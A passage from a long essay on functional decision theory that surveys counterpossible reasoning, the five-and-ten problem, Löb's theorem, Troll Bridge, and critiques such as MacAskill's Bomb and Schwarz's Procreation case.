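Yet some counterpossibles seem to have right answers. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) gives the example of P = NP, the unproved statement that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. If P = NP were true, much of the internet's cryptography would fail. That would still seem correct if somebody proved that P and NP differ, although classical logic would then equally support the claim that if P = NP, the cryptography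 would be unbreakable.

### Taking the graph as given

Yudkowsky and Soares wanted an operator for supposing any mathematical statement φ, but could not define one. They write it as true(φ). For instance, P(Riemann | true(not TPC)) would be her probability that the Riemann hypothesis would hold if the twin prime conjecture were false. (According to the conjecture, infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two.) The theory would then need no graph:

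FDT*(P, x) = argmax_a E(V | true(FDT(P̲, x̲) = a))

Defining the operator requires deciding which mathematical facts change along with φ and which stay fixed. If the twin prime conjecture has a proof, then supposing the conjecture false means supposing that some step of the proof fails, and logic does not determine which one.

The equation that Yudkowsky and Soares adopt instead avoids this, because Pearl's do operator changes only the nodes that the arrows reach. When the agent sets her output to "two boxes" in Newcomb's problem, her act and the prediction change, but she does not go on to infer impossibilities such as a round square. To draw the arrows, however, someone must first decide what would be different if the function returned something else. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the problems of agents who are part of the world they reason about, makes a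 similar point about decision problems in general. Anyone who describes a problem from outside has already divided the world into an agent and everything else, with a place left for the agent, "which is most of the work". Pearl showed how to find causal arrows by observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares know of no such method for logical arrows, and they call the lack of one perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT.

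Topper describes the same gap as a problem of model-building. The agent starts with her model x of the world, adds the option she is considering, and revises whatever has to change to accommodate it. This gives her a hypothetical model x′, from which she calculates the outcome in the ordinary way. EDT, CDT and FDT differ in what they revise. Topper suggests choosing between them by their results, and has agents who follow them compete in a simulated evolutionary setting. We can learn from this which agents earn more, because the experimenter actually runs different algorithms side by side, but an agent can't learn from it which arrows to draw in her model. Topper concedes that nobody has a method for detecting these dependencies in raw data.

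In the variant that Yudkowsky and Soares call FDT′, the agent copies the best of a list of other functions, but the difficulty remains. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem she imagines using a substitute function but leaves the forecast of her real function unchanged, and let p be the probability that box B is full. "Always take one box" then has an expected payoff of p × $1,000,000, and "always take both" earns $1,000 more, as in CDT. To get FDT's answer, she has to change the forecast too, which again requires supposing that her real function returns something it does not.

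Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an open conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. An FDT agent also needs only a narrow range of counterpossibles, such as how a prediction would change if her algorithm returned something else, and people seem to manage those. This is more encouraging about an agent who is still deliberating than about one who has already worked out her output, since the mathematicians' ease depends on not yet knowing which supposition is impossible.

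Schwarz doubts that the agent's beliefs within such a hypothetical are still probabilities. If one statement entails another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. The axioms of arithmetic entail that f(x) = b, but in the hypothetical the agent is still certain of the axioms and gives f(x) = b a probability of zero. The proof of Joyce's theorem, which Yudkowsky and Soares extend to FDT, assumes that supposing something never breaks this rule. The problem does not show in a small graph, because the axioms are not among its nodes and surgery always leaves a proper distribution over the nodes it has. It appears once the agent uses her arithmetic to check the hypothetical. The observer with the two calculators broke the same rule when she gave each possible product a 50% chance, so the fault is common among logically uncertain reasoners, but Joyce's theorem does not cover her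 either.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that CDT is no better off, because only one physical act is possible in a deterministic world and a CDT agent imagines the others anyway. But the two kinds of impossibility differ. No past could have led f to return c for the input x, whereas a slightly different past could have led her body to take one box, and that past can be described without contradiction.

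### The five-and-ten problem

Without a graph from somebody else, an agent might work out what follows from each option by proving things about her own source code. Demski and Garrabrant use a very easy choice to show how this can fail. An agent may take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. She knows her own program and the program that describes the rest of the world, which simply pays out whatever she takes. Her program runs as follows:

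1. Spend a long time looking for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y", where x and y are 0, 5 or 10.
2. If a proof turns up in which x is greater than y, take the $5.
3. Otherwise, take the $10.

She looks certain to take the $10. But the "if" in these sentences is the "if" of formal logic, where "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. If she does not take the $10, then "if I take the $10, I get $0" and "if I take the $10, I get a million" are both true.

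Let P be the sentence "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0". Suppose she finds a proof of P. She then takes the $5, because 5 is greater than 0, and gets $5, so the first half of P is true. The second half is also true, because she does not take the $10. She has chosen the worse option even though the proof contains no error. She turns down the $10 because she can prove that it would pay nothing, which is provable only because she turns it down. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof.

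So far this shows only that such a proof would bear itself out if she found one. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, shows that there is one to find. Write □P for "P is provable". The theorem is

□(□P → P) → □P

By Löb's theorem, if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P. We have just argued from the agent's program that if P is provable, then P is true, and she can read the same program and make the same argument. P is therefore provable, and she finds the proof and takes the $5 if she searches for long enough, so giving her more time to think can make her choice worse.

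The proof of the theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself, which a formal system can build by the same technique as quining. Let S be the sentence "if S is provable, then P".

1. Suppose S is provable. The system then proves "if S is provable, then P", since that is what S is.
2. A system of this kind can also confirm its own proofs, so it proves that S is provable.
3. From these two results it proves P. So if S is provable, P is provable.
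4. By assumption, if P is provable, then P is true. So if S is provable, then P.
5. Step 4 is S itself. We have now proved S, so S is provable, and P follows by step 4.

The system can carry out every step itself, so it proves P.

### Patches for the spurious proof

The agent's program is lopsided, because finding a proof can lead her only to take the $5. She could instead act on the first proof she finds about what the two options pay. If she tries short proofs before long ones, she soon finds that the $5 bill pays $5 and the $10 bill pays $10. Demski and Garrabrant warn that this works only because the example's world is so simple. If we replace that world with a program that pays the same amounts but is much harder to analyse, the legitimate proof gets longer. The spurious proof hardly gets longer, since it never has to go through the details of the world, so she may find it first.

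Uncertainty about the hardware does not solve the problem either. An agent who is 95% sure she faces the five-and-ten problem can make the same mistake within that 95%. In the other 5%, she may, like the agent who feared cosmic rays, be imagining that she took the $10 because her circuits were damaged.

Another patch, called the chicken rule, has the agent take an action at once if she ever proves that she will not take it. A sound system can then never prove that she won't take the $10, since finding such a proof would make her take it. This also rules out the spurious proof that taking the $10 pays $0. She can easily prove that taking it pays $10, so she could combine the two proofs to show that she does not take it.

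People who face this choice do not seem to need a special rule. Someone who knows she will take the $10 might imagine taking the $5 and think, "I'd have to be blind!" The thought is absurd, but it still leads her to take the larger bill. Demski and Garrabrant worry about the opposite case, in which an agent is about to take the $5 and makes an absurd prediction about taking the $10.

### Two formalisations from 2015

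Soares and Fallenstein tried to define the best available action for a deterministic agent in a deterministic world. One attempt uses a graph with a node for each algorithm, as in FDT. They illustrate its difficulties with a prisoner's dilemma in which the opponent does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

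Cooperate: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6

Refuse: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

The agent should cooperate, and the calculation is easy once the graph has one arrow to the opponent's act from her algorithm and another from a source of randomness. But a program that could identify every exact copy of her algorithm would not find the first arrow, because this opponent is not a copy. She also needs a rule for how far a change to her algorithm's node spreads to algorithms that correlate with hers without referring to it, and Soares and Fallenstein could not supply one.

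Their other attempt dispenses with the graph and searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers:

1. List the possible outcomes from best to worst.
2. For each outcome in turn, go through the available actions.
3. Return the first action for which PA proves "if the algorithm returns this action, this outcome follows".
4. If there is no such proof for any outcome, return the first action in alphabetical order.

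Against an exact copy in the same dilemma, the procedure first looks for a proof that one of the actions leads to the outcome 3. It finds none, since the copy always does the same as the agent. It then tries the outcome 2, finds a proof that cooperating leads there, and returns "cooperate". This works even if nobody has noticed the copy. The proof also covers a predictor that runs the same algorithm in an unfamiliar programming language.

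The procedure also takes the $10 in the five-and-ten problem, because it has the effect of a chicken rule without a separate line for one. Soares and Fallenstein credit the argument to Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. Suppose PA could prove that the procedure does not return some action. By explosion, PA would then prove that this action leads to the best outcome on the list. The procedure would therefore return either that action, which contradicts the proof, or another action that provably leads to the best outcome. So unless the procedure has already found the best outcome, there is no action it can prove it won't take, and every implication it finds is genuine.

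The reasoning holds only when the procedure evaluates its own choice. Soares and Fallenstein apply it to a program that always returns "Low", in a world where returning "High" would earn 3, "Med" 2 and "Low" 1. PA easily proves that the program never returns "Med", so it also proves that if the program returned "Med", the outcome would be 3. If the procedure checks "Med" before "High", it outputs "Med" as the best action. They ask whether such a program is any more an agent than a rock with "Low" written on it. But we can see clearly enough what would follow if it returned "High", and the proof search gets it wrong.

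The longer paper *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* adds a game by Vladimir Slepnev in which the procedure earns less than a weaker reasoner. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote; otherwise both get nothing. A human who has heard that her opponent is a superb predictor writes 9, expecting the opponent to foresee this and write 1. Because the proof-based agent can predict her choice, it writes 1 and gets $1, while she gets $9.

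The procedure needs unlimited computing power, which Soares and Fallenstein excuse because they want to define a good choice, not to write a practical program. More seriously, it can act only on certainties. In most Newcomb-style problems the predictor is sometimes wrong, so PA proves neither that one-boxing pays $1,000,000 nor that it pays nothing.

### Conditioning on the output

Wei Dai's 2009 approach allows for probabilities. To evaluate a policy T, an agent with source code S takes "S is equivalent to T" as an axiom, recomputes her logical uncertainties and then her expected utility, and drops the axiom afterwards. Dai thought of this as an evidential counterpart to TDT. The agent conditions on a fact about her own output, whereas a TDT agent would intervene on that output.

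This calculation doesn't require a graph. Suppose an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma with scores of 5, 3, 1 and 0 against a program she has only partly analysed. Whichever output she supposes her own algorithm gives, she thinks the other program is 90% likely to give the same one. Cooperating is then worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7, and defecting is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4. The 90% comes directly from her beliefs about the two programs.

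But she can't exclude the correlations that surgery removes. If she supposes that she returns A6 in Drescher's example, she can infer that A6 is the better action. An observation can also link her output to a digit of pi. Like an EDT agent, she cannot evaluate an option she is certain to reject. Yudkowsky and Soares mention conditioning on logical facts as another possible basis for FDT, but say that nobody has defined conditional probabilities that work for false logical statements.

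In 2015, Soares and Fallenstein also thought there was no satisfactory theory of logical uncertainty to build on. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published one the following year, an algorithm called logical induction. It works like a market in which simple programs bet on mathematical statements, and the prices serve as probabilities. The algorithm sets the prices so that no program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. An agent who uses it assigns a sensible probability to "I return c" long before she can compute what she returns, and she can learn from a series of similar decisions.

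This still does not give her reliable estimates for options she never takes. A bet on what she gets if she takes the $10 is called off whenever she takes the $5, so a program that bets on a false answer loses nothing as long as she keeps taking the $5. Demski and Garrabrant describe a general pattern in which a bad hypothetical leads the agent to avoid an action, so she never gets the evidence that would correct the hypothetical.

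One remedy, called epsilon-exploration, is to make the agent explore with a small probability epsilon, so that she occasionally tries each action at moments she cannot predict. She will then find out that the $10 bill pays $10. But she learns the result of taking an action unpredictably, which may differ from the result of taking it as a policy. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, she applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read her source code. Suppose the job pays $1,000 and she could steal another $500. If she steals only when exploring, the interviewer may overlook it, and she learns that stealing pays $1,500. If she adopts stealing as her policy, the interviewer turns her down and she gets nothing. Exploration therefore leads her to ignore the predictor.

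### Troll Bridge

Abram Demski's post *Troll Bridge* presents a harder test, based on results by Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge. Crossing safely is worth 10 and staying put is worth 0. If she crosses for a dumb reason, a troll will blow up the bridge, which is worth −10. In the simplest version, the troll blows it up if she crosses and PA is inconsistent. The agent looks for proofs of what each action leads to, picks the action with the highest utility she can prove, and stays put by default. This kind of agent passes the five-and-ten test.

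She can reason as follows:

1. Suppose that I cross, and that PA proves "if I cross, I get −10".
2. I would cross only if PA also proved that crossing leads to something better, such as 10.
3. PA can confirm that I cross by following my program to the end. It therefore proves that I get both −10 and 10, so it is inconsistent.
4. In that case the troll blows up the bridge, and I do get −10.

The agent has proved that "if I cross, I get −10" is true if it is provable. By Löb's theorem it is provable, so she stays put. Demski objects to her certainty that the bridge would have blown up, because she reasons as though crossing would make arithmetic inconsistent. He does not object to her staying, since she acts only on proofs and no consistent system like PA can prove its own consistency.

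In a probabilistic version, this certainty makes her give up a likely gain. The agent now takes the action with the higher expected utility, except that a chicken rule makes her cross if she gives crossing a probability of zero. The troll blows up the bridge only if she crosses because of that rule. Suppose she thinks it 99% likely that her logic is consistent. If she weighed the risk, crossing would be worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8. But the earlier argument still applies. If she could prove that crossing leads to −10, she would never cross for its expected utility. She would cross only because of the chicken rule, and the troll would then blow up the bridge. By Löb's theorem she can prove that crossing leads to −10, so she values it at −10. She would stay put even if the explosion lowered her utility by only a millionth of a unit.

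A commenter found her reasoning sane, because if she crosses, she must have proved her own consistency, and only an inconsistent reasoner can do that. Demski replied with the example of a chess player considering an unusual move. If the player reasons that she would have to be mad to play it, and that a mad player would lose the rest of the game, she will reject the move without examining it. But the move may seem mad only because she never plays it. She should first work out where it leads without assuming anything about her sanity.

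Demski calls Troll Bridge "the real smoking lesion". The agent treats her own act as evidence of a hidden fault, as an EDT agent treats smoking, although her evidence is a proof. Surgery would block this inference. If she set her output to "cross" and left its causes alone, the probability that her logic is consistent would stay at 99%, and she would cross. But cutting the output off from its causes cost the agent $999,000 when a predictor read her estimates and stopped before the final line of her program. So surgery at the output is not a general remedy. It also needs a graph, which proof-based agents were supposed to do without.

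The post also extends the argument to agents who learn by exploring. If the troll blows up the bridge whenever they cross as an experiment, a similar proof applies. According to Demski, an agent who uses logical induction may cross safely for a long time, then find the proof and stop. He omits the derivation, and this is the least secure part of the argument. A logically uncertain agent might cross because she has not yet found the proof that crossing is bad, which is neither an experiment nor a sign of inconsistency. Demski has to rule out that case before he can apply Löb's theorem.

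The original form of the puzzle was a reply to Scott Garrabrant, who had proposed judging counterpossibles by the length of proofs. Roughly, B counts as a real consequence of supposing A if the proof of "if A, then B" is much shorter than any proof that A is false. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a world in which action 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, while any other action pays 5. The agent chooses 1 only if PA proves that it pays 10. If she chooses 1, PA therefore proves that she gets 10, and hence that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA can prove that only if it is inconsistent, so she gets 0. This is a short proof that if she chooses 1, she gets 0, and PA contains no proof that she doesn't choose 1. By Garrabrant's test, it would therefore be true that "if she chose 1, she would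 get 0", which hardly anyone would believe of a world where arithmetic is consistent.

Agents who reason by proof need something like the chicken rule to avoid spurious proofs, but Troll Bridge exploits that rule. Demski does not want to drop it, because spurious proofs are much more common than trolls. He acknowledges that the problem may be too hard and that agents may have to remain vulnerable to it.

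### Supposing a different kind of agent

Schwarz asks why the supposition has to be a mathematical falsehood. The agent could instead suppose, "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem." Some possible agents do choose A, so nothing impossible follows, and she can keep all her beliefs about arithmetic. The supposition also concerns a particular person at a particular time. Schwarz thinks philosophers understand such suppositions fairly well but have no good model for supposing that a function gives a certain output wherever anyone runs it. He wonders, for example, whether the function's outputs for other problems would stay the same.

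In Newcomb's problem, the proposal can work the way FDT does. If the predictor examined what kind of agent the chooser is, supposing that she is a one-boxer changes the prediction, so she expects a full box. She has to give up her certainty that she runs her actual program, but Schwarz sees no reason to hold that fixed.

The drawback is that she must now decide how the difference came about. In the possible world most like ours where she takes one box, a few neurons may fire differently at the last moment, long after the predictor left. The prediction is then unchanged, and she reaches the same conclusion as CDT. For the box to be full, she has to suppose that the difference arose early enough for the predictor to have seen it. But if she supposes that it arose too early, she may also change things that should stay fixed, such as whether she has a gene that inclines people to choose one way.

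The twin prisoner's dilemma is harder still for this proposal. When the agent supposes that she is the kind of agent who cooperates, this implies nothing about her twin, who is a separate person with her own copy of the program. If the twin stays as she is, refusing is worth $1,000 more, so the agent refuses, as she does when she sets a physical decision rule in a mechanised causal graph. She could stipulate that the two remain alike in every hypothetical, and she would then cooperate, but she would need to know which other people and machines the stipulation covers. This is the same question that subjunctive dependence raises, although she no longer has to suppose something that contradicts arithmetic.

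### Weaker logics and narrower questions

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) addresses one part of the problem, Löb's theorem itself. Many models of agents in philosophy, economics and computer science assume that whatever an agent knows is true, which means accepting "if I know P, then P" for every P. If the agent can also form sentences about her own knowledge and meets the usual conditions for Löb's theorem, she can derive every P, including the false ones. Models of belief have the same problem even if they assume only that she never believes a contradiction. The paper presents two logics of knowledge and belief that avoid this result.

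An agent who reasoned in such a logic could not reach the spurious proof about the $10 in the usual way. But she would still need an account of counterpossibles. If her logic kept the classical "if" and she learned in some other way that she was going to take the $5, "if I take the $10, I get $0" would still be true for her.

In *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, the July 2026 post, the agent asks a narrower question and searches for equivalent systems. She needs no "true" operator because she doesn't ask what all of mathematics would be like if her function returned something else, but she gets usable arrows only where she can find an equivalence.

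## Judging whether the computed choice is the right one

An agent with a trustworthy graph can work out what would follow from each output of her algorithm, but she still needs a reason to act on those results instead of the ones she would get by intervening on her physical act. Defenders of output surgery mostly argue that its users do well, and critics reply with problems in which its users knowingly harm themselves.

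### The argument from payoffs

Yudkowsky and Soares judge a theory by how much utility its followers would get on average if they faced a problem many times. Suppose followers of each theory face Newcomb's problem and then the smoking lesion problem, 20% of each group have the lesion, and everyone would enjoy smoking. Choosing whether to smoke doesn't affect who has the lesion, so 79.4% of each group don't get cancer.

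| | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT agents | $990,000 | $794,000 | $1,784,000 |
| CDT agents | $11,000 | $795,000 | $806,000 |
| FDT agents | $990,000 | $795,000 | $1,785,000 |

FDT agents do best across Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion problem because they take one box in the first and smoke in the second. Gibbard and Harper thought no rational agent could consistently do both. Bentham's Bulldog objects that EDT agents would do best in the smoking lesion problem, since they smoke less and non-smokers are healthier. That would be true only if the lesion were rarer among EDT agents. If it is equally common in every group, EDT agents get cancer as often as anyone else and miss the pleasure of smoking.

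Causal decision theorists accept the figures for Newcomb's problem but say that the predictor rewards irrationality. Any rule can look good in a problem designed to suit it. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of "alphabetical decision theory", which recommends whichever option comes first in the alphabet and would make its followers rich if a predictor paid only them. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this rule gives bad advice nearly everywhere else, whereas the rationality of one-boxing is what's in dispute. Newcomb's predictor also responds only to what she expects an agent to do, not to how the agent decides.

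They add that even a defender of CDT should be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, and that hiding the correct theory's textbooks from her would be strange. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill replies that his hopes for her would depend on the world she lived in. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would want her to follow anything else. He also wouldn't want her to always calculate by any of the three theories, because rough rules of thumb would serve her better.

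MacAskill also distinguishes a criterion of rightness from a decision procedure. In chess, checkmate determines who has won, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will lose to one who follows good rules of thumb. He regards CDT and EDT as criteria for judging acts. In his view, even if FDT is a profitable procedure, the acts it recommends may not be right.

### Agents who need no precommitment

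Yudkowsky argues from CDT's own standard. He imagines Gloria, who works out which type of decision leads to the best expected outcome and then makes that decision. Reena is a causal agent who can make binding resolutions, so before the predictor examines her, she resolves to take one box. If she doesn't know which problem is coming, she can resolve to do whatever Gloria would do. Following CDT thus leads Reena to make herself decide as Gloria does, though Gloria can do so without a resolution or advance warning of the problem.

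The conversion is incomplete because a resolution can affect only later predictions. Suppose the predictor examined Reena at 6 a.m. and she first considers making a resolution at 7 a.m. By her own calculation, binding herself to take one box would cost her $1,000 and gain her nothing. CDT recommends imitating Gloria only when the prediction comes after the resolution, while Gloria takes one box in either case.

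Defenders of CDT also deny that a useful commitment makes the later act rational. Schwarz agrees that an agent who can bind herself before the prediction should do so, but he says she then carries out her earlier plan like an automaton rather than deciding to take one box. MacAskill proposes a "global" CDT that judges acts and characters separately. On this view, defecting in a prisoner's dilemma could be the right act even if the right sort of person to be is someone who cooperates. Demski, commenting on MacAskill's critique, thinks the best procedures should lead to the best policies, and the best policies to the best acts. CDT's defenders can consistently reject that requirement, so the argument from precommitment will persuade only people who already accept the requirement.

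In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz describes another way to produce agents who cooperate, which is to change what they care about. In his prisoner's dilemma, two clones get five years each if both confess and one year each if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. Suppose one clone cares as much about the other's sentence as her own. If the other stays silent, their sentences total two years if she also stays silent and ten if she confesses. If the other confesses, the total is ten either way. Silence is never worse, so a CDT agent with these values can stay silent. She would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks such problems practically never arise in a world like ours.

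### Trying the other option once

Yudkowsky concedes that no observation can show what would have happened if an agent had chosen otherwise. But he suggests that agents could try the other option, "just one time for curiosity". A causal agent who always takes both boxes expects that box B would be empty if she took only that box. If she tries it, she will find $1,000,000, because the predictor will have foreseen the experiment.

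An evidential agent who doesn't know that she lacks the gene for throat abscesses can run a similar test. She avoids gum because she associates chewing it with the high rate of abscesses among carriers. If she chewed gum for a few months, she would get abscesses at the low rate of non-carriers who chew. According to Yudkowsky, only a timeless agent can try the other option and get the result she predicted for it.

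The causal theorist replies with Bob's earlier example, in which an outside force presses the button without the predictor's knowledge. If the force presses "both boxes" for a habitual one-boxer, she gets $1,001,000, as CDT implies. The causal theorist can also say that a round in which the one-boxer acts from curiosity is special, so she should expect the predictor to make a different prediction.

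An agent who tries an option out of curiosity changes her algorithm's output before the predictor forecasts it, whereas an outside force changes only her act. Each experiment confirms the theory that intervenes on the variable the experiment changes, so someone who doubts that the output is the right variable to set has no reason to accept the first experiment as decisive. The first experiment does have the advantage that the agent carries it out by making a decision, which is what she wants advice about.

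Yudkowsky also objects that a causal agent may need to predict her choice before she makes it. Suppose box B was full in 63 of the last 100 rounds. A third button takes both boxes and places a $100 bet that pays $500 if box B is full. An agent who puts the chance of a full box at 63% values the bet at 0.63 × $500 − $100 = $215, so she presses the button. But the predictor foresaw that she would take both boxes, so she will almost certainly lose the $100. To avoid this, she has to realise before she chooses that she will take both boxes, and lower her 63% estimate accordingly.

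The curiosity test works less well once the agent has seen what the predictor did. If an FDT agent sees a full box and takes both boxes as an experiment, she leaves with $1,001,000, although she had valued that option at only about $11,000. She can reply that a predictor who foresaw the experiment would nearly always have left the box empty, so she would rarely get to run it.

### Why dominance cannot settle the dispute

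The dominance argument for taking both boxes makes no appeal to long-run wealth, but it holds the prediction fixed while the act changes. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3,159 for 6,288 + 1,048 while the sum is still 7,336. They define another kind of dominance, which holds fixed whatever doesn't depend on the agent's output. In Newcomb's problem, this is whether the predictor is right:

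| | Predictor is right (99%) | Predictor is wrong (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Neither option dominates in this table, so an FDT agent has to weigh the columns by their probabilities. If the predictor is never wrong, only the first column remains, and one-boxing dominates. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a third version, based on conditioning, in which refraining "dominates" smoking in the lesion problem. This version just compares expected values, so it isn't really dominance. Anyone who appeals to dominance has already chosen a method of building hypotheticals, and can't use the result as independent evidence for that method.

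### A bomb in plain view

MacAskill's Bomb problem, from his critique of FDT, removes the agent's uncertainty about the outcome of each option. She must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will slowly burn her to death if she takes that box. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left only if the predictor expected her to take Right. The predictor errs once in 10²⁴ cases and left a note saying that the prediction was Right. The agent is the last person in the universe and nobody will predict her choices again, so she has no reputation to protect.

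Suppose the simulated agent also saw the bomb and the note, and let V be the value in dollars of the agent's survival. An FDT agent sets her output for what she has seen and compares the expected losses:

Left: 10⁻²⁴ × V

Right: (1 − 10⁻²⁴) × $100

In the remaining cases, she finds no bomb in Left and takes it for free. Left has the smaller expected loss if V, the dollar value she places on her life, is below about $10²⁶, roughly a trillion times the world's annual economic output. If V is $10 million, the expected loss from Left is a tiny fraction of a cent, so she takes Left even when the bomb is in it. CDT and EDT agents pay the $100 and live.

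MacAskill thinks her choice violates a basic constraint on any decision theory, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. It says that an agent who is certain what each option will bring should take the best one. He adds that a similar principle applies when the agent is nearly certain. Bentham's Bulldog agrees that the rarity of the situation is irrelevant to someone in it.

Defenders look at everyone who might have faced the predictor. The table shows what we should expect among 10²⁴ agents of each kind.

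| | Agents who would take Left | Agents who would take Right |
|---|---|---|
| Number who see a bomb | 1 | All but 1 |
| Deaths | 1 | 0 |
| Total paid | $0 | About $10²⁶ |

In the discussion below MacAskill's critique, Demski argues that we should judge a policy by the probabilities that define the problem. He compares an agent who regrets taking Left to a gambler who accepts a bet at excellent odds, loses, and then calls the bet irrational. He also thinks that anyone who states a decision problem should have in mind a way to predictably put agents into it. Another commenter compares MacAskill to someone who calls the victims of a plane crash fools for boarding the plane.

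These comparisons leave out the fact that the agent in front of the bomb can still take Right and live, while the gambler and the passengers have no choice left to make. Looking only at people who see a bomb is also not misleading in the way that looking only at people who received the termite letter was. Paying could not remove anyone's termites, but taking Right would save the agent's life.

MacAskill suspects that judging by earlier probabilities also gives bad advice in ordinary life. Suppose someone expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, then tasted both and found she prefers hummus. He says she should still choose avocado if she goes by her earlier probabilities. Demski answers that she would be choosing a policy, and "choose whichever I turn out to like" has a higher expected value than "always choose avocado". As with Wei Dai's urn, the best policy leads to the same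 choices as ordinary updating unless someone's prediction depends on what she would do after learning something.

Guaranteed Payoffs also has consequences that many people dislike. A commenter describes a predictor that offers a bet on a fair coin, paying the agent $2 if she wins and asking her for $1 if she loses. The predictor pays only if it expects that she would have paid after losing. An agent who would pay gains 50 cents on average. But Guaranteed Payoffs requires an agent who has lost to keep her dollar, so a predictor that foresees this will never pay her. For the same reason, the principle requires a hitchhiker who has reached the city not to pay the driver.

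MacAskill doesn't specify whether the simulated agent in his story sees a bomb, which could change the answer. If she sees an empty Left box, the prediction depends only on what the agent would do when she sees no bomb, so an FDT agent who sees a bomb can safely take Right. If the simulated agent does see a bomb, the real agent may wonder whether she is the simulation. A commenter points out that an agent who cares only about herself should still take Right, since nothing she does matters to her if she is a simulation that is about to end. UDT can't represent this kind of selfishness, because it assigns utilities to whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is the agent.

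Another commenter suspects that people misjudge the bomb case because they have difficulty with tiny probabilities, and suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and making errors more common. With an error rate of 1%, taking Left costs an average of $10 and taking Right an average of $99. An FDT agent who sees the fine in Left would then pay $1,000 to avoid paying $100. This is less shocking, but she still chooses an option that she knows is worse for her now.

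The forum post *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (August 2025) argues that one-boxing must be right in Newcomb's problem if the agent and the predictor depend on the same decision procedure. A critic can accept this and still think someone who has seen a bomb shouldn't choose as if she hadn't seen it.

Bentham's Bulldog has a variant in which the bad outcome is common. A predictor puts everyone to sleep and wakes only those who, it expects, will painfully cut off a leg thirty years later. It is 99.9% accurate. If waking is worth W and losing the leg costs L, an FDT agent calculates:

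Cut off the leg: 0.999 × (W − L)

Refuse: 0.001 × W

She cuts off the leg if W is even slightly greater than L. Nearly every FDT agent wakes up and later loses a leg, so defenders can't reply that such an agent almost never faces the choice. They have to say that she gives up the leg in return for having woken, just as the hitchhiker gives up money in return for the ride. But unlike the hitchhiker's money, which goes to the driver, the lost leg benefits nobody.

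### Procreation

In Bomb, an agent's output affects a prediction about her, whereas in the Procreation case from Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory*, the agent's output affects whether she exists. She knows that having a child would make her miserable, though she would rather be miserable than never have existed. She also has reason to think that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT.

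Suppose her life is worth 100 without a child and 60 with one, and never existing counts as 0. There is a 50% chance that her father's choice depended on the output she is setting. Otherwise, he would have had her anyway.

Have a child: 60

Don't have a child: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 100 = 50

The FDT agent has a child and is miserable. A CDT agent notes that she already exists, compares 60 for having a child with 100 for staying childless, and stays childless. Schwarz emphasises that the FDT agent is considering what everyone who follows FDT would do, not the effects of her own character, which had no influence on her father.

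A reader of Schwarz's post replied that nobody could face this problem if each person's choice always matched his father's. Each father would have had a child only because he might otherwise not have existed. Some first ancestor had no such reason and would have stayed childless, so none of his descendants would exist. The reader added that if the choices only probably match, FDT makes the agent more likely to exist. Schwarz answered that he had meant the probabilistic version, and that he saw no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better in it.

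Whether FDT fathers do better than CDT fathers depends on who is counted. Among people who exist, a group of FDT fathers whose children choose as they did averages 60, and a group of CDT fathers who stay childless averages 100. If we also count one unborn child for each CDT father, at a value of 0, the CDT average falls to 50. "Utility achieved on average" therefore gives no clear ranking when the choice determines who exists.

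### Which step the counterexamples hit

An agent can set her output without going back to the beliefs she had before her observation. The table compares this method with CDT and FDT.

| | Set the act (CDT) | Set the output, hold observations fixed | Set the output, recompute observations (FDT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Two boxes | One box | One box |
| Bomb | Right | Right | Left |
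| Leg | Keep it | Keep it | Cut it off |
| Procreation | No child | No child | Child |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | Refuse to pay | Refuse to pay | Pay |

The middle method keeps one-boxing and avoids the results that critics find absurd. So Bomb, the leg case and Procreation are objections to recomputing what the agent has already observed, not to setting the output as such. MacAskill writes that FDT in any form will violate Guaranteed Payoffs, but an agent using the middle method would comply with it. However, the driver would leave her in the desert, and she would wish she had bound herself to pay.

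Two other objections do apply to the surgery itself. One is that there may be no fact about which systems run the agent's algorithm. The other is that nobody has a general account of how to suppose that the algorithm gives an output it doesn't actually give. Both objections apply equally to the middle method.

### What makes a problem fair

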